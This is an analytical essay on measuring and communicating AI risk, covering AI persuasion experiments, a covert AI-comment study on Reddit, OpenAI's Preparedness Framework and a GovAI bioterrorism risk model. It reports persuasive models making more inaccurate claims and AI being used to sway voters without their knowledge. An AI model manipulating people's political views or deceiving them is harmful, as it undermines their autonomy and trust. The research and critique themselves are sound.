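The experiments also tested the fear, encouraged by the GPT-4 debates, that AI is more persuasive when it has personal information about people. Giving the models this information added 0.43 points, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Salvi and colleagues' result may be particular to short debates, or their estimate may have been high by chance. The best evidence now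 is that the kinds of personalisation tested so far make AI slightly more persuasive.

Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues published *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* in *Nature*. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans chatted with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and rated their preference from 0 to 100. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?*, Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris after talking to a pro-Harris bot, and Harris supporters moved more than two points towards Trump after talking to a pro-Trump one. The shifts averaged about ten points in Canada, with about 1,500 participants, and Poland, with about 2,100.

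AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) summarised the two papers by saying that chatbots moved opposition voters' preferences by "10 percentage points or more in many cases". That is accurate for Canada and Poland, but the effect was less than half as large in the American presidential election, which is the one most readers will think of. David Rand, a senior author of both papers, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect", though substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements.

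A four-point average shift on such a scale can reflect different numbers of changed votes, so it doesn't mean that 4% of voters changed sides. Suppose 100 Trump supporters all start at 20, where 100 is full support for Harris. If they all move to 24, the average rises by four points and no vote changes. If five of them jump to 100 and the rest stay at 20, the average also rises by four points, but five votes change.

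The comparison with advertising has a similar weakness. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both papers, compare the chatbots' effect of two or three points on a rating scale with an estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. These figures aren't directly comparable because one measures ratings and the other measures votes. Advertisements can also reach people who would never agree to talk to a chatbot. Chatbots are probably still more persuasive than advertisements to someone who completes the conversation.

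### More facts, and more wrong ones

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims made by their models and rated 81% of them accurate. They did most of the checking with another language model, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. The settings that made models more persuasive usually also made them less accurate. When GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

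The researchers then estimated the effect of an AI that combined the most persuasive settings. It would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. It would also make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, which is between six and seven false or misleading claims. The average AI in the study made 5.6 checkable claims per conversation, 16% of them inaccurate, or about one.

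The study by Hackenburg and colleagues doesn't support the conclusion that the models persuade people by lying. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims, but its persuasiveness didn't rise (the estimate was 0.73 points lower, a null result). Across all conditions, inaccurate claims didn't add to persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Models that made more claims tended to be more persuasive, and they also tended to get more of their claims wrong.

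False claims seem to persuade about as well as true ones. Lin and colleagues found that models supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told all the models to stick to facts.

### Compared with whom?

Although these teams found large effects, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found almost none. It combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and estimated an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.093. If opinions on a 100-point scale typically vary by 25 points around the average, that effect is half a point.

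The two results don't conflict, because Hölbling and colleagues compared language models with human persuaders. If a model and a person each move opinion by eight points, the difference between them is zero. "AI is no more persuasive than people" can therefore be true even when AI is very persuasive, and shortening it to "AI isn't persuasive" understates the finding. Huang and Wang's earlier and broader review of 121 experiments, *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, also found AI as persuasive as people overall, but it covered many kinds of "AI agents", including robot journalists.

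The studies behind the average of 0.02 also varied a lot. Five of the twelve estimates came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven came from single written messages with no conversation. The search for studies ended in May 2025.

A much better test of AI against people came a year later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 8.2 points further than ordinary people. The 4.6-point estimate pools the AI's results across experiments. Within the debaters' own experiment, the gap was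 6.0 points.

Then 43 of the debaters came back for coaching. They practised against the AI, read its instructions, and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their results improved by one point, which wasn't statistically significant, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. The AI had been answering in under a second with almost 300 words at a time, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as the debaters did, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

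The size of "the effect of AI" thus depends on the other side of the comparison:

| Comparison with a persuasive AI conversation | Difference |
|---|---|
| No persuasion (GPT-4o, 2025) | About 9 points |
| A 200-word message from the same model (2025) | 2.9 points |
| Elite debaters (2026) | 6.0 points |
| The same debaters after coaching (2026) | 4.1 points |
| Coached debaters, with the AI at human speed and length (2026) | 0.0 points |

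The interval in the last row runs from −1.7 to 1.6, so this null result rules out a large difference. It may also help explain the meta-analysis. Salvi and colleagues, for example, told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and their human debaters wrote more. But the 2026 models are also newer, and nobody has tested the older ones without the length limit in the same experiment.

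The last row could mean that AI is no more skilled at persuasion than people are and only writes faster. Its speed still adds to the risk, because a campaign that uses AI has no reason to slow it down.

### Three times, five times, or one and a half points

In the 2026 experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. According to the abstract, the AI was "more than 3x more effective".

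Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, a ratio of 3.2. The canvassers' effect is small and uncertain, with an interval from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the ratio is very uncertain. If the gap between the AI and the canvassers stayed at 14.7 pence while the canvassers' effect moved from the bottom of its interval to the top, the ratio would fall from about 11 to about 2. The gap is much better established, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence, and is more useful to a fundraiser. The share of people who gave anything was six percentage points higher with the AI.

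Ratios become even less reliable as effects fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 earlier participants for their opinions again, mostly about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, no longer detectable. A journalist could truthfully divide these numbers and report that the AI had gone from 1.8 times to nearly five times as persuasive as people, even though its lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5.

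Earlier follow-ups were much shorter. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found about a third. Researchers can fairly call this durable if they say how long they waited. After ten months, about 14% remained, which is small but hard to explain as participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear. The effect on donations was no longer detectable, for either the AI or the canvassers, when participants made a new decision about four and a half months later.

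### The experiment on Reddit

In late 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich began testing AI on people who, unlike all these participants, hadn't signed up for a study. For four months, without telling anyone, they posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to commenters who change their view.

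The results appear in an unpublished extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). It gives these rates of success:

| Comments | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI with personal details inferred from the user's posting history | 18.0% |
| AI with only the text of the post | 16.8% |
| AI trained on earlier successful comments | 9.0% |
| Human users | 2.7% |

The abstract summarises this as persuasive rates "between three and six times higher than the human baseline". Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* described the responses as between three and six times "more persuasive", and The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gave the same multiple. As with the press releases on health, the striking number came from the researchers and the outlets repeated it fairly accurately, but the comparison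 behind it has problems.

The researchers randomly assigned posts to one of the three kinds of AI comment, but assigned none to a human persuader. The 2.7% is the rate for ordinary comments by anyone who replied, including hasty one-sentence replies. The AI wrote 16 drafts for each comment and another model picked the best, so a fair human equivalent would be a motivated writer with time to revise.

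The human success rate also depends on how many people comment on each post. If a post attracts 30 human comments and its author awards one of them a delta, the humans' success rate is 3%, however good the winning comment was. The AI typically replied about 15 minutes after a post appeared, when there may have been little competition. The abstract says the results held after the researchers accounted for timing, but it doesn't show the analysis.

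The AI commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers discarded those that were later deleted, which left 478. This would raise the success rate if people were more likely to delete a post when the discussion hadn't changed their minds. The three rates imply between 43 and 86 successful comments among the 478 posts, depending on the size of the groups. If none of the deleted posts had produced a success, the overall rate would have been between 4% and 8%. That's still above the human rate of 2.7%, which may need the same correction. The Decoder reports that the accounts received 137 deltas in all, so they must have earned some outside the results in the abstract.

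Besides reporting the multiple, the researchers wrote that their best AI ranked in the 99th percentile of the forum's active users, and that this approached "thresholds that experts associate with the emergence of existential AI risks". Nothing in the experiment connects deltas to human extinction. A delta is a public acknowledgement that a comment changed someone's view in some way, given on a forum for people who have offered to reconsider.

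Without a full paper or the data, outsiders can't recalculate the human baseline or find out what happened on the deleted posts, and repeating the experiment would mean deceiving people again. The forum's moderators told users in April 2025 about what they called an "unauthorized experiment", and the researchers abandoned the study after the backlash. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university stood by its approval of the research but gave the lead researcher a warning.

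The conclusion that AI out-persuades people may well be right. In the 2026 experiments, which randomly assigned consenting participants, AI was more persuasive than even expert persuaders. These experiments are the evidence to cite for that conclusion, but AI's advantage over people in changing opinions was far smaller than sixfold.

### From opinions to votes

To change an election, a chatbot has to reach voters, keep their attention and change their minds, and the change has to last until they vote. Suppose a million people vote. A campaign gets 2% of them to hold a full conversation with its chatbot, 3% of those decide to switch sides, and a third of the switchers stick with it until election day. That switches 200 votes, which changes the margin by 400 votes, or 0.04 percentage points. If half the electorate had the conversation, the same chatbot would change the margin by a full point.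 Better models can raise the share of people who switch, but the effect depends just as much on the share who have the conversation, which no survey experiment measures.

Persuasion effects measured in experiments may not carry over to real campaigns. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), who ran one of the large experiments, wrote that it "remains unclear" whether people would keep up demanding political discussions with an AI outside a paid survey. Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) pointed out, and voters in a real campaign might not. Real campaigns also have opponents, who can tell voters that the chatbot is biased. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less effective at correcting misconceptions about economics when people perceived it as politically biased.

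Many warnings before the 2024 elections were about effects on this scale. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee that one of his greatest concerns was models' ability to manipulate people through one-on-one conversation, with an election coming the next year. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk for the following two years and named AI as one reason.

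Later reviews of AI in elections found much less harm than many people had feared. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found that half of the 78 uses of AI they examined in elections around the world involved no intention to deceive. They judged that content similar to the deceptive half could have been made cheaply without AI. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the UK general election, and 11 in the European and French elections together. In November 2024 it reported no evidence that such material had measurably affected the result of the US presidential election.

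These reviews are good evidence against a visible flood of fakes swinging elections, but poor evidence about small effects. The Turing Institute said it found no measurable effect partly because it lacked data on voters' behaviour. A typical opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so it would usually miss a one-point shift. Even a perfect poll couldn't show whether AI had caused the shift, because no comparable electorate voted without AI. The review therefore supports the claim that there is no evidence AI changed the result, but not the claim that AI didn't change it.

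The reviews also counted images, recordings and articles that had spread widely enough for someone to notice, while the experiments tested private conversations with chatbots, which leave no such public trace. In their 2026 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. A count of viral deepfakes from the US midterms of November 2026 would therefore leave out the form of persuasion with the strongest experimental support. To measure its effect, campaigns would have to offer the chatbot to a random selection of voters and compare their behavior with that of voters who weren't offered it, as political scientists have long done with canvassing.

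### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In its first Preparedness Framework, a policy for managing severe risks, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025), no longer includes persuasion. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion had not even become a "research category", the framework's label for risks that OpenAI studies but doesn't formally track.

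OpenAI gave two main reasons for leaving persuasion out of its risk framework. It already prohibits the use of its products to manipulate political views and has safeguards to back this up, and persuasion didn't meet the criteria for inclusion. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and novel, and its harm must be immediate or irreversible.

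The evidence fits some of these criteria better than others. Persuasion is measurable, and arguably easier to measure than help with biological weapons, since researchers can safely test it on thousands of people. Severity is OpenAI's best argument. Its framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars, and no persuasion study has come near to showing harm on that scale. Some effects could be irreversible, because an election result stands even if voters' opinions drift back over the following months.

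The evidence has changed most on novelty. In April 2025, published comparisons suggested that models were about as persuasive as people, so OpenAI could reasonably say that AI added little that was new. Since June 2026, there has been good evidence that AI beats champions at persuasion. OpenAI's decision was defensible when it was made but now has weaker support, as does a null result from an old model.

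The ban on political manipulation answers a different question. It restricts what customers may do with OpenAI's products, whereas the framework is supposed to assess what the models could do. It also has no hold over models that anyone can download. In the 2025 experiments, extra training raised the effect of a small open model from about six points to about nine, roughly level with GPT-4o as it had been the previous August. (OpenAI couldn't have prevented this by tracking its own models either.)

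OpenAI's decision to drop the persuasion category doesn't in itself understate the risk, because OpenAI did not claim that persuasion was harmless. Treating the category's absence as a finding that the risk is low does understate it. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe read the decision more carefully in Fortune (2025), suggesting that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of "a core risk category".

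The change also affects what the public can find out. The framework no longer requires OpenAI to add safeguards when a model reaches a set level of persuasiveness, or to measure how persuasive a new model is before releasing it. The best figures now come from outside researchers, including those at the UK AI Security Institute who ran the 2025 and 2026 experiments, and their results can appear long after the model's release.

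## What calibrated statements of risk require

A journalist can report a persuasion experiment or a biology trial faithfully without telling readers how likely serious harm is, which is what they most want to know. No test measures that likelihood directly, so somebody has to estimate it, and the public needs some reason to trust the estimate.

A forecaster is calibrated if claims they give a 70% chance come true about 70% of the time, claims they give a 10% chance come true about 10% of the time, and so on. Checking this takes many claims. If a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of 100 unrelated claims, anywhere from about 61 to 79 could easily come true by chance. A result of 65 would therefore be consistent with calibration, but 50 would show overconfidence. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. A forecaster who knows that 30% of trials in a field succeed, and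 gives every trial a 30% chance, is calibrated but can't help anyone pick out the promising ones.

Catastrophes are too rare for this kind of scoring. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a certain kind of man-made epidemic at 0.15% and another puts it at 1.05%. If ten years pass without one, the first expert's figure implied a 98.5% chance of that outcome and the second's implied 90%. Someone who began undecided between them should still give the second expert's figure a 48% chance of being right. It would take about 330 years without an epidemic to make the odds 20 to 1 in favour of the first, and AI will have changed a great deal by then.

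Researchers can score forecasts of nearer and more common events, such as the outcome of a trial or the next model's result on a fixed test. A forecaster's good record on these is some reason to trust their forecasts of a catastrophe, but not a very strong one, because the two kinds of forecast may need different skills.

### From a test result to deaths per year

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) sets out a way to turn a test result into an estimate of risk. The report, published by the AI policy nonprofit GovAI, covers only the danger that an individual or a group of up to five people engineers a virus that causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. Righetti estimates the yearly toll by multiplying six quantities, separately for biologists with doctorates, other people with science or engineering degrees, and everyone else.

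The table gives Righetti's figures for the middle group. In the hypothetical AI scenario, one trial has found that AI raises the share of graduates who can do the laboratory work by ten percentage points, and another has found that it helps them write satisfactory attack plans.

| Quantity | Today | AI scenario | 90% range today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates with enough money | 20 million | 20 million | 10 to 40 million |
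| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 1% | 11% | 0.1% to 4% |
| Share of those who would overcome the other practical obstacles | 26% | 26% | 10% to 70% |
| Share of those who would try in a given year | 0.03 in a million | 0.06 in a million | 0.003 to 0.3 in a million |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 10% to 40% |
| Deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 0.1 to 10 million |

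(The summary tables in the GovAI report label the third quantity as the share who would be "caught or stopped", but the calculation uses it as the share who would succeed. Anyone quoting the label would reverse the meaning.)

The first three rows give 52,000 capable people today and 572,000 in the AI scenario. Multiplying by the fourth row gives 0.0016 attempts a year today, or one every 640 years, and 0.034 in the scenario, or one every 29 years. Applying the last two rows gives about 780 deaths a year today and 17,000 in the scenario, which is 22 times as many. The imagined trial results account for only a factor of 11. The remaining factor of two comes from Righetti's assumption that more people would try if they expected to succeed, which no trial of novices can test.

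Across all three groups, Righetti estimates that the number of capable people would rise elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but that the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%. The risk grows more slowly because much of it today comes from biologists with doctorates, who can often do the work already and who, in the model, are ten times as likely to try.

The uncertainty also multiplies. If every quantity in the table were at the bottom of its range, the toll today would be 0.03 deaths a year, and if every quantity were at the top it would be 1.3 million. All six are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the combined range can be approximated by squaring the logarithm of each range's width, adding the squares and taking the square root:

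√[(log 4)² + (log 40)² + (log 7)² + (log 100)² + (log 4)² + (log 100)²] ≈ 3.5

The top of the combined range is then about 10^3.5, or 3,000, times the bottom. Even a laboratory trial that removed all doubt about the second row would only reduce this ratio to about 1,200. Most of the uncertainty is about how many people would try and how many would die, and testing a model doesn't help much with either.

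Righetti asked six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) to review the model and give their own figures. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic was 0.1% today and 0.6% in the scenario. They had read a draft first, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eleven independent estimates would be. Their ranges also widened as the quantities got further from what the test measured, from about tenfold for the number of capable people to a hundredfold for the chance of an epidemic and a thousandfold for deaths.

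The GovAI report's headline figures, 2,000 "expected" deaths a year today and 14,000 in the scenario, appear to be the middle results of many simulations rather than the averages. With a range as lopsided as 146 to 35,000, the average could be about four times the middle result. The average is usually better for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because it gives the worst outcomes their full weight.

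### What forecasters made of one trial

The Forecasting Research Institute used people's judgement to connect a real trial to risk. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues of 77 people who did not yet know the results of Active Site's laboratory trial of novices. Respondents predicted what share of each trial group would complete the three core tasks.

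| | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median of 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The overall forecast for the internet-only group wasn't clearly wrong, since a result of 6.6% from 76 people is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14%. The 27% forecast for the AI group was wrong, because it is far above any rate compatible with the result. The superforecasters did best and the virologists worst, but the groups of forecasters were small and the differences between them weren't statistically significant.

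The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would, deliberately or by accident, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that led to at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, and the middle half of estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. After learning the trial's results, 65 of the forecasters answered again: 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

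Parry and colleagues then asked the forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial in 2026 found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it. In that case, their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.7%. So they thought a fivefold uplift would go with roughly a doubling of the risk. By their estimates, a headline announcing that AI had made a man-made pandemic five times as likely would overstate such a result. The doubling is also a judgement that nobody has tested by measurement.

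The forecasters' estimate and the GovAI model, which shows a sevenfold rise, cover different dangers, so their results need not conflict. The forecasters' 0.3% includes laboratory accidents and attacks by skilled groups, and giving novices better information would hardly change either risk. The absolute increases are closer, at 0.4 and 0.9 percentage points.

Parry and colleagues also scored the forecasters on 12 questions whose answers were known. The 15 who scored best had put the outbreak risk at 0.18% and lowered it to 0.10% after the results. That is mild evidence for a lower figure, but people who are good at predicting how students will do in a laboratory may not be good at predicting pandemics.

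The forecasters said beforehand how various results would change their estimates, so readers can see how much weight the forecasters gave the trial as evidence. Laboratories' own reports mostly lack this information.

### Words, numbers and trust

Many public statements use words such as "unlikely" instead of numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gives such words fixed meanings. For example, "very likely" means a chance above 90%, and "unlikely" means one below 33%.

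Budescu, Por and colleagues, in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, showed members of the public in 24 countries sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probability each one was meant to convey. In every sample, people's answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) gives the average reading of "very likely" as 62%.

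If people read statements about AI in the same way, the same vocabulary could lead them to underestimate how certain a well-established finding is and overestimate how probable a remote danger is.

Half of the people in the study could look up the words in the panel's table, while the other half always saw the numbers beside the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Budescu (2016) reported in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* that the second format worked better in all the samples. But Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net that only about 40% of people gave answers within the panel's definitions even when they saw the numbers. Budescu also recommended redefining the words to match ordinary usage and letting authors give a narrower range when the evidence allows it.

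Two phrases for the same probability can also leave different impressions. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues compared negative phrases such as "it is unlikely" with positive ones such as "there is a small possibility" in eight experiments with 4,150 people (*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*). People took both to mean roughly 20%. But in one experiment, 48% thought a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22% when the scientist called it "a small possibility". A numerical probability worked about as well as the positive phrase.

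Numbers are better still for AI catastrophes, because no everyday word separates 0.15% from 1.05%.

Officials and scientists sometimes worry that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments that tested this with 4,249 people, using figures such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some participants saw only the figure. Others also saw a numerical range, or a sentence saying that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations, a small drop, and the sentence lowered it by 0.55. The range hardly changed trust in the people who produced the figure, while the sentence lowered it by 0.21.

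In a fifth experiment, visitors to the BBC News website saw different versions of a real article, one of which gave the unemployment rate as "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The 1,531 readers who answered a survey found the figure less certain when it had a range, but van der Bles and colleagues detected no loss of trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023), which tested COVID-19 statistics with over 10,000 people, similarly found that a range may slightly lower trust in the number but not in its source.

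So an organisation risks little by printing an ordinary range, and it should do that instead of giving a vague warning. Ranges for AI risk are much wider than ordinary ones, though. Readers who accept an unemployment rate of 3.7% to 4.1% as knowledge may take "between 0.02% and 1.4% a year" for guesswork. One of the experiments varied the width of the range and found little effect, but its widest range was only four times as wide as its narrowest.

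### How the international review words its evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) mostly describes the strength of evidence in words, and its wording follows a pattern across the three kinds of risk.

| Risk | Stated firmly | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | AI matches or beats experts on many tests of relevant knowledge | "Substantial uncertainty" about the effect on risk in practice |
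| Cyber | "Strong evidence" that criminals and state-backed attackers use AI | Whether AI has made attacks larger or more severe overall |
| Persuasion | Many laboratory studies in which AI changed people's beliefs | Evidence from real-world settings "remains limited" |

In each row, the firm statement is about what AI can do or who uses it, and the open question is how much harm follows. This division faithfully summarizes the research up to late 2025. Bengio and colleagues also often explain why a question is open, which is more helpful than just calling it "uncertain". For example, they point out that a rise in recorded cyberattacks could reflect better detection.

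They are less careful in places. Their summary states that an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software" in a competition, but according to the chapter on cyberattacks, these were 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted, and nobody knows how many others the software contained. The biology chapter refers to a "real-world uplift study" that found substantial assistance, but the study it cites appears to be Anthropic's trial of written plans. The cyber chapter also calls AI "very likely" to have contributed to a rise in phishing and deepfakes without giving a probability, and the climate research suggests that readers will read this as not far above 50%.

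Some of the review's wording is also out of date. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI couldn't yet carry out cyberattacks autonomously, and compared its persuasiveness mainly with that of non-experts. By July 2026, investigators had described ransomware that ran most of an attack alone, and AI had out-persuaded champion debaters. Anyone quoting the review should therefore give its cut-off date, December 2025.

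### A template and three headlines

Two sentences are enough for a faithful claim about a test:

*In [date], [people or system] using [model and settings] achieved [result] on [task], against [result] for [comparison group] ([range]). The test did not measure [the next step towards harm].*

A claim about risk needs a third:

*[Person or organisation] puts the chance of [harm] by [date] at [range], based mainly on [data, forecasts or judgement].*

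The third sentence separates the estimate from the test so that readers don't mistake a judgement for a measurement. A headline has no room for all this, but writers who fill in the template first will more easily see what they can say in the headline.

| Published headline | Rewritten headline | What the article should say first |
|---|---|---|
| "GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low" (DeepLearning.AI) | OpenAI trial leaves open how much GPT-4 helps people plan biological threats | In a trial OpenAI published in 2024, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher out of ten for accuracy on written tasks than biologists with only the internet, and students scored 0.25 higher. With 25 people in each group, this could be chance. Nobody tried to carry out a plan. |
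| "Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI" (TechRadar) | Researchers link eight ransomware gangs to AI but don't show which attacks used it | Eight gangs that the researchers labelled as AI users carried out 2,272 of the 2,811 attacks by ten gangs in 2024. The researchers reported no check of individual attacks. |
| "Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality" (PsyPost) | GPT-4 out-argued people in short online debates when it had their personal details | GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64% of comparisons that weren't ties (range 56% to 72%). Without the personal details, it did not do significantly better than people. The study did not measure votes. |

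The cyber headline no longer includes a percentage because there is no result to put in the template. A headline like PsyPost's would have much better support if it were about 2026 models.

### Careful wording that nobody reads

Many people will never see the template's second sentence. In the research on health news, most stories left out a caveat even when the press release included it. In the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, the word "estimated" made no detectable difference to how certain a figure seemed to people.

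A claim's limits are more likely to survive editing if they are part of the main statement than if they are added afterwards. An editor can cut "may" from "AI may help novices make a virus" without noticing that the meaning has changed. It's harder to cut "written test" from "AI beat virologists on a written test", because readers could then no longer tell what AI beat them at. An editor could still remove the limit, but including it adds only a few words.

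### High stakes and loud warnings

Some people accept all this for ordinary news but not for catastrophes. They argue that if missing a real danger could lead to millions of deaths, and a false alarm costs some money and causes some inconvenience, it's better to overstate a risk than understate it.

The stakes justify asking for more evidence before anyone declares a system safe. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes that the evidence required for a safety claim should grow with how severe and irreversible a failure would be, as it does in aviation. Because this rule is about claims of safety, a company that follows it can say "we haven't shown that this model is safe" and add safeguards without having to say that the model is dangerous.

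How likely a harm is and what people should do about it are separate questions, because even a small probability can justify a large response. In the GovAI scenario, AI adds 0.9 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths a year at about $100 billion, using a US government figure for the value of preventing a death. A safeguard that halved the added risk would be worth about $50 billion a year. At a cost of $1 billion, it would be worth buying even if the estimate of the risk were nearly 50 times too high. A campaigner can therefore put the added risk at about 1% a year and still call for the safeguard.

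Exaggerating the probability would also make it harder to decide which danger to address. An official who can fund either pandemic defences or network security needs to know which risk is greater. If campaigners on both sides inflate their figures, the money goes to whichever group exaggerates more.

This answer works less well in practice, because people don't multiply probabilities by costs. *Using specific language to describe risk and probability* describes their responses to very small probabilities as closer to all or nothing. Below some level of concern they treat the event as impossible, and above it they may do more than the probability justifies. People who hear an accurate "0.3% a year" might therefore do nothing, when an exaggeration would have led them to act.

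Even truthful wording can affect decisions. Juanchich and colleagues describe a computer game in which people were less likely to evacuate when told that a landslide was "unlikely" than when told that it had "a small probability". A speaker has to choose some wording, so in practice nobody can completely separate describing a risk from influencing what people do about it. The best a speaker can do is choose an accurate phrasing and state the recommendation openly instead of implying it through the wording of the probability.

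There may also be no single neutral probability to report. The GovAI estimate of today's epidemic risk spans a factor of 70, so speakers can quote the top or bottom of the range, depending on how cautious they are, and still quote the source correctly. Giving the whole range solves this for patient readers. Other readers need a single figure, and whoever chooses it will be guided partly by how much they worry about overstating or understating the risk.

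### Details that could help attackers

Safety researchers have good reasons to withhold some of what they know. Righetti deliberately gave less detail about the 20% chance that a release becomes an epidemic than about the other quantities, and based that figure largely on private conversations with experts. Readers can't check it, even though the estimated toll is directly proportional to it. The law also limits what researchers can test. Bengio and colleagues point out that a realistic study of weapons development could break national security laws or international treaties, so researchers often use harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones.

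But most of the template covers information that would be of little use to an attacker, such as how many people took part in a trial, how the comparison group did, how wide the range was and when the test took place. The dangerous parts are usually the exact task, the model's answers and the methods for getting round its safeguards. A company can describe the task in general terms, say that it is withholding the rest, and publish a hash so that others can detect later changes to the text. Navaie proposes a "disclosure ladder" with four levels and a procedure for deciding disputes about hazardous information.

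Some results are dangerous to publish. For example, if a trial found which obstacle AI removes most easily, attackers could use that result to decide where to begin. In such cases, the honest public statement is short, names who has seen the evidence, and says that readers can't check it.

### When accuracy doesn't pay

A company that publishes a wide range and a list of limits can look worse than a rival that announces only that its model passed. A campaign group that admits it doesn't know may raise less money than one that claims to have proof. Navaie treats this as a coordination problem, in which everyone would benefit from higher standards but whoever adopts them first is at a disadvantage.

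Stating risk in calibrated terms may be less of a disadvantage than people think. In the health research, exaggerated press releases didn't get significantly more coverage than accurate ones, and in the trust experiments, giving a numerical range did little to reduce trust. But neither kind of study covers investors or donors, who may respond differently.

Admitting limits is easier than getting a claim independently checked. In a pilot review of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found a substantial discussion of limits or remaining risk in nine, but no independent check of the central claim in any. The sample is tiny and only one person coded it. With none in ten, the true share with an independent check could still be as high as about 28%. But the contrast makes sense, since a paragraph on limitations takes an author an hour, while an independent check takes someone else months and might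 show that the author was wrong.

If a regulator or a group of journals required the template's sentences from everyone at once, nobody would be at a disadvantage for adopting them first. A company could still choose a test it expected to pass, so outsiders would also need to choose and run some of the tests.
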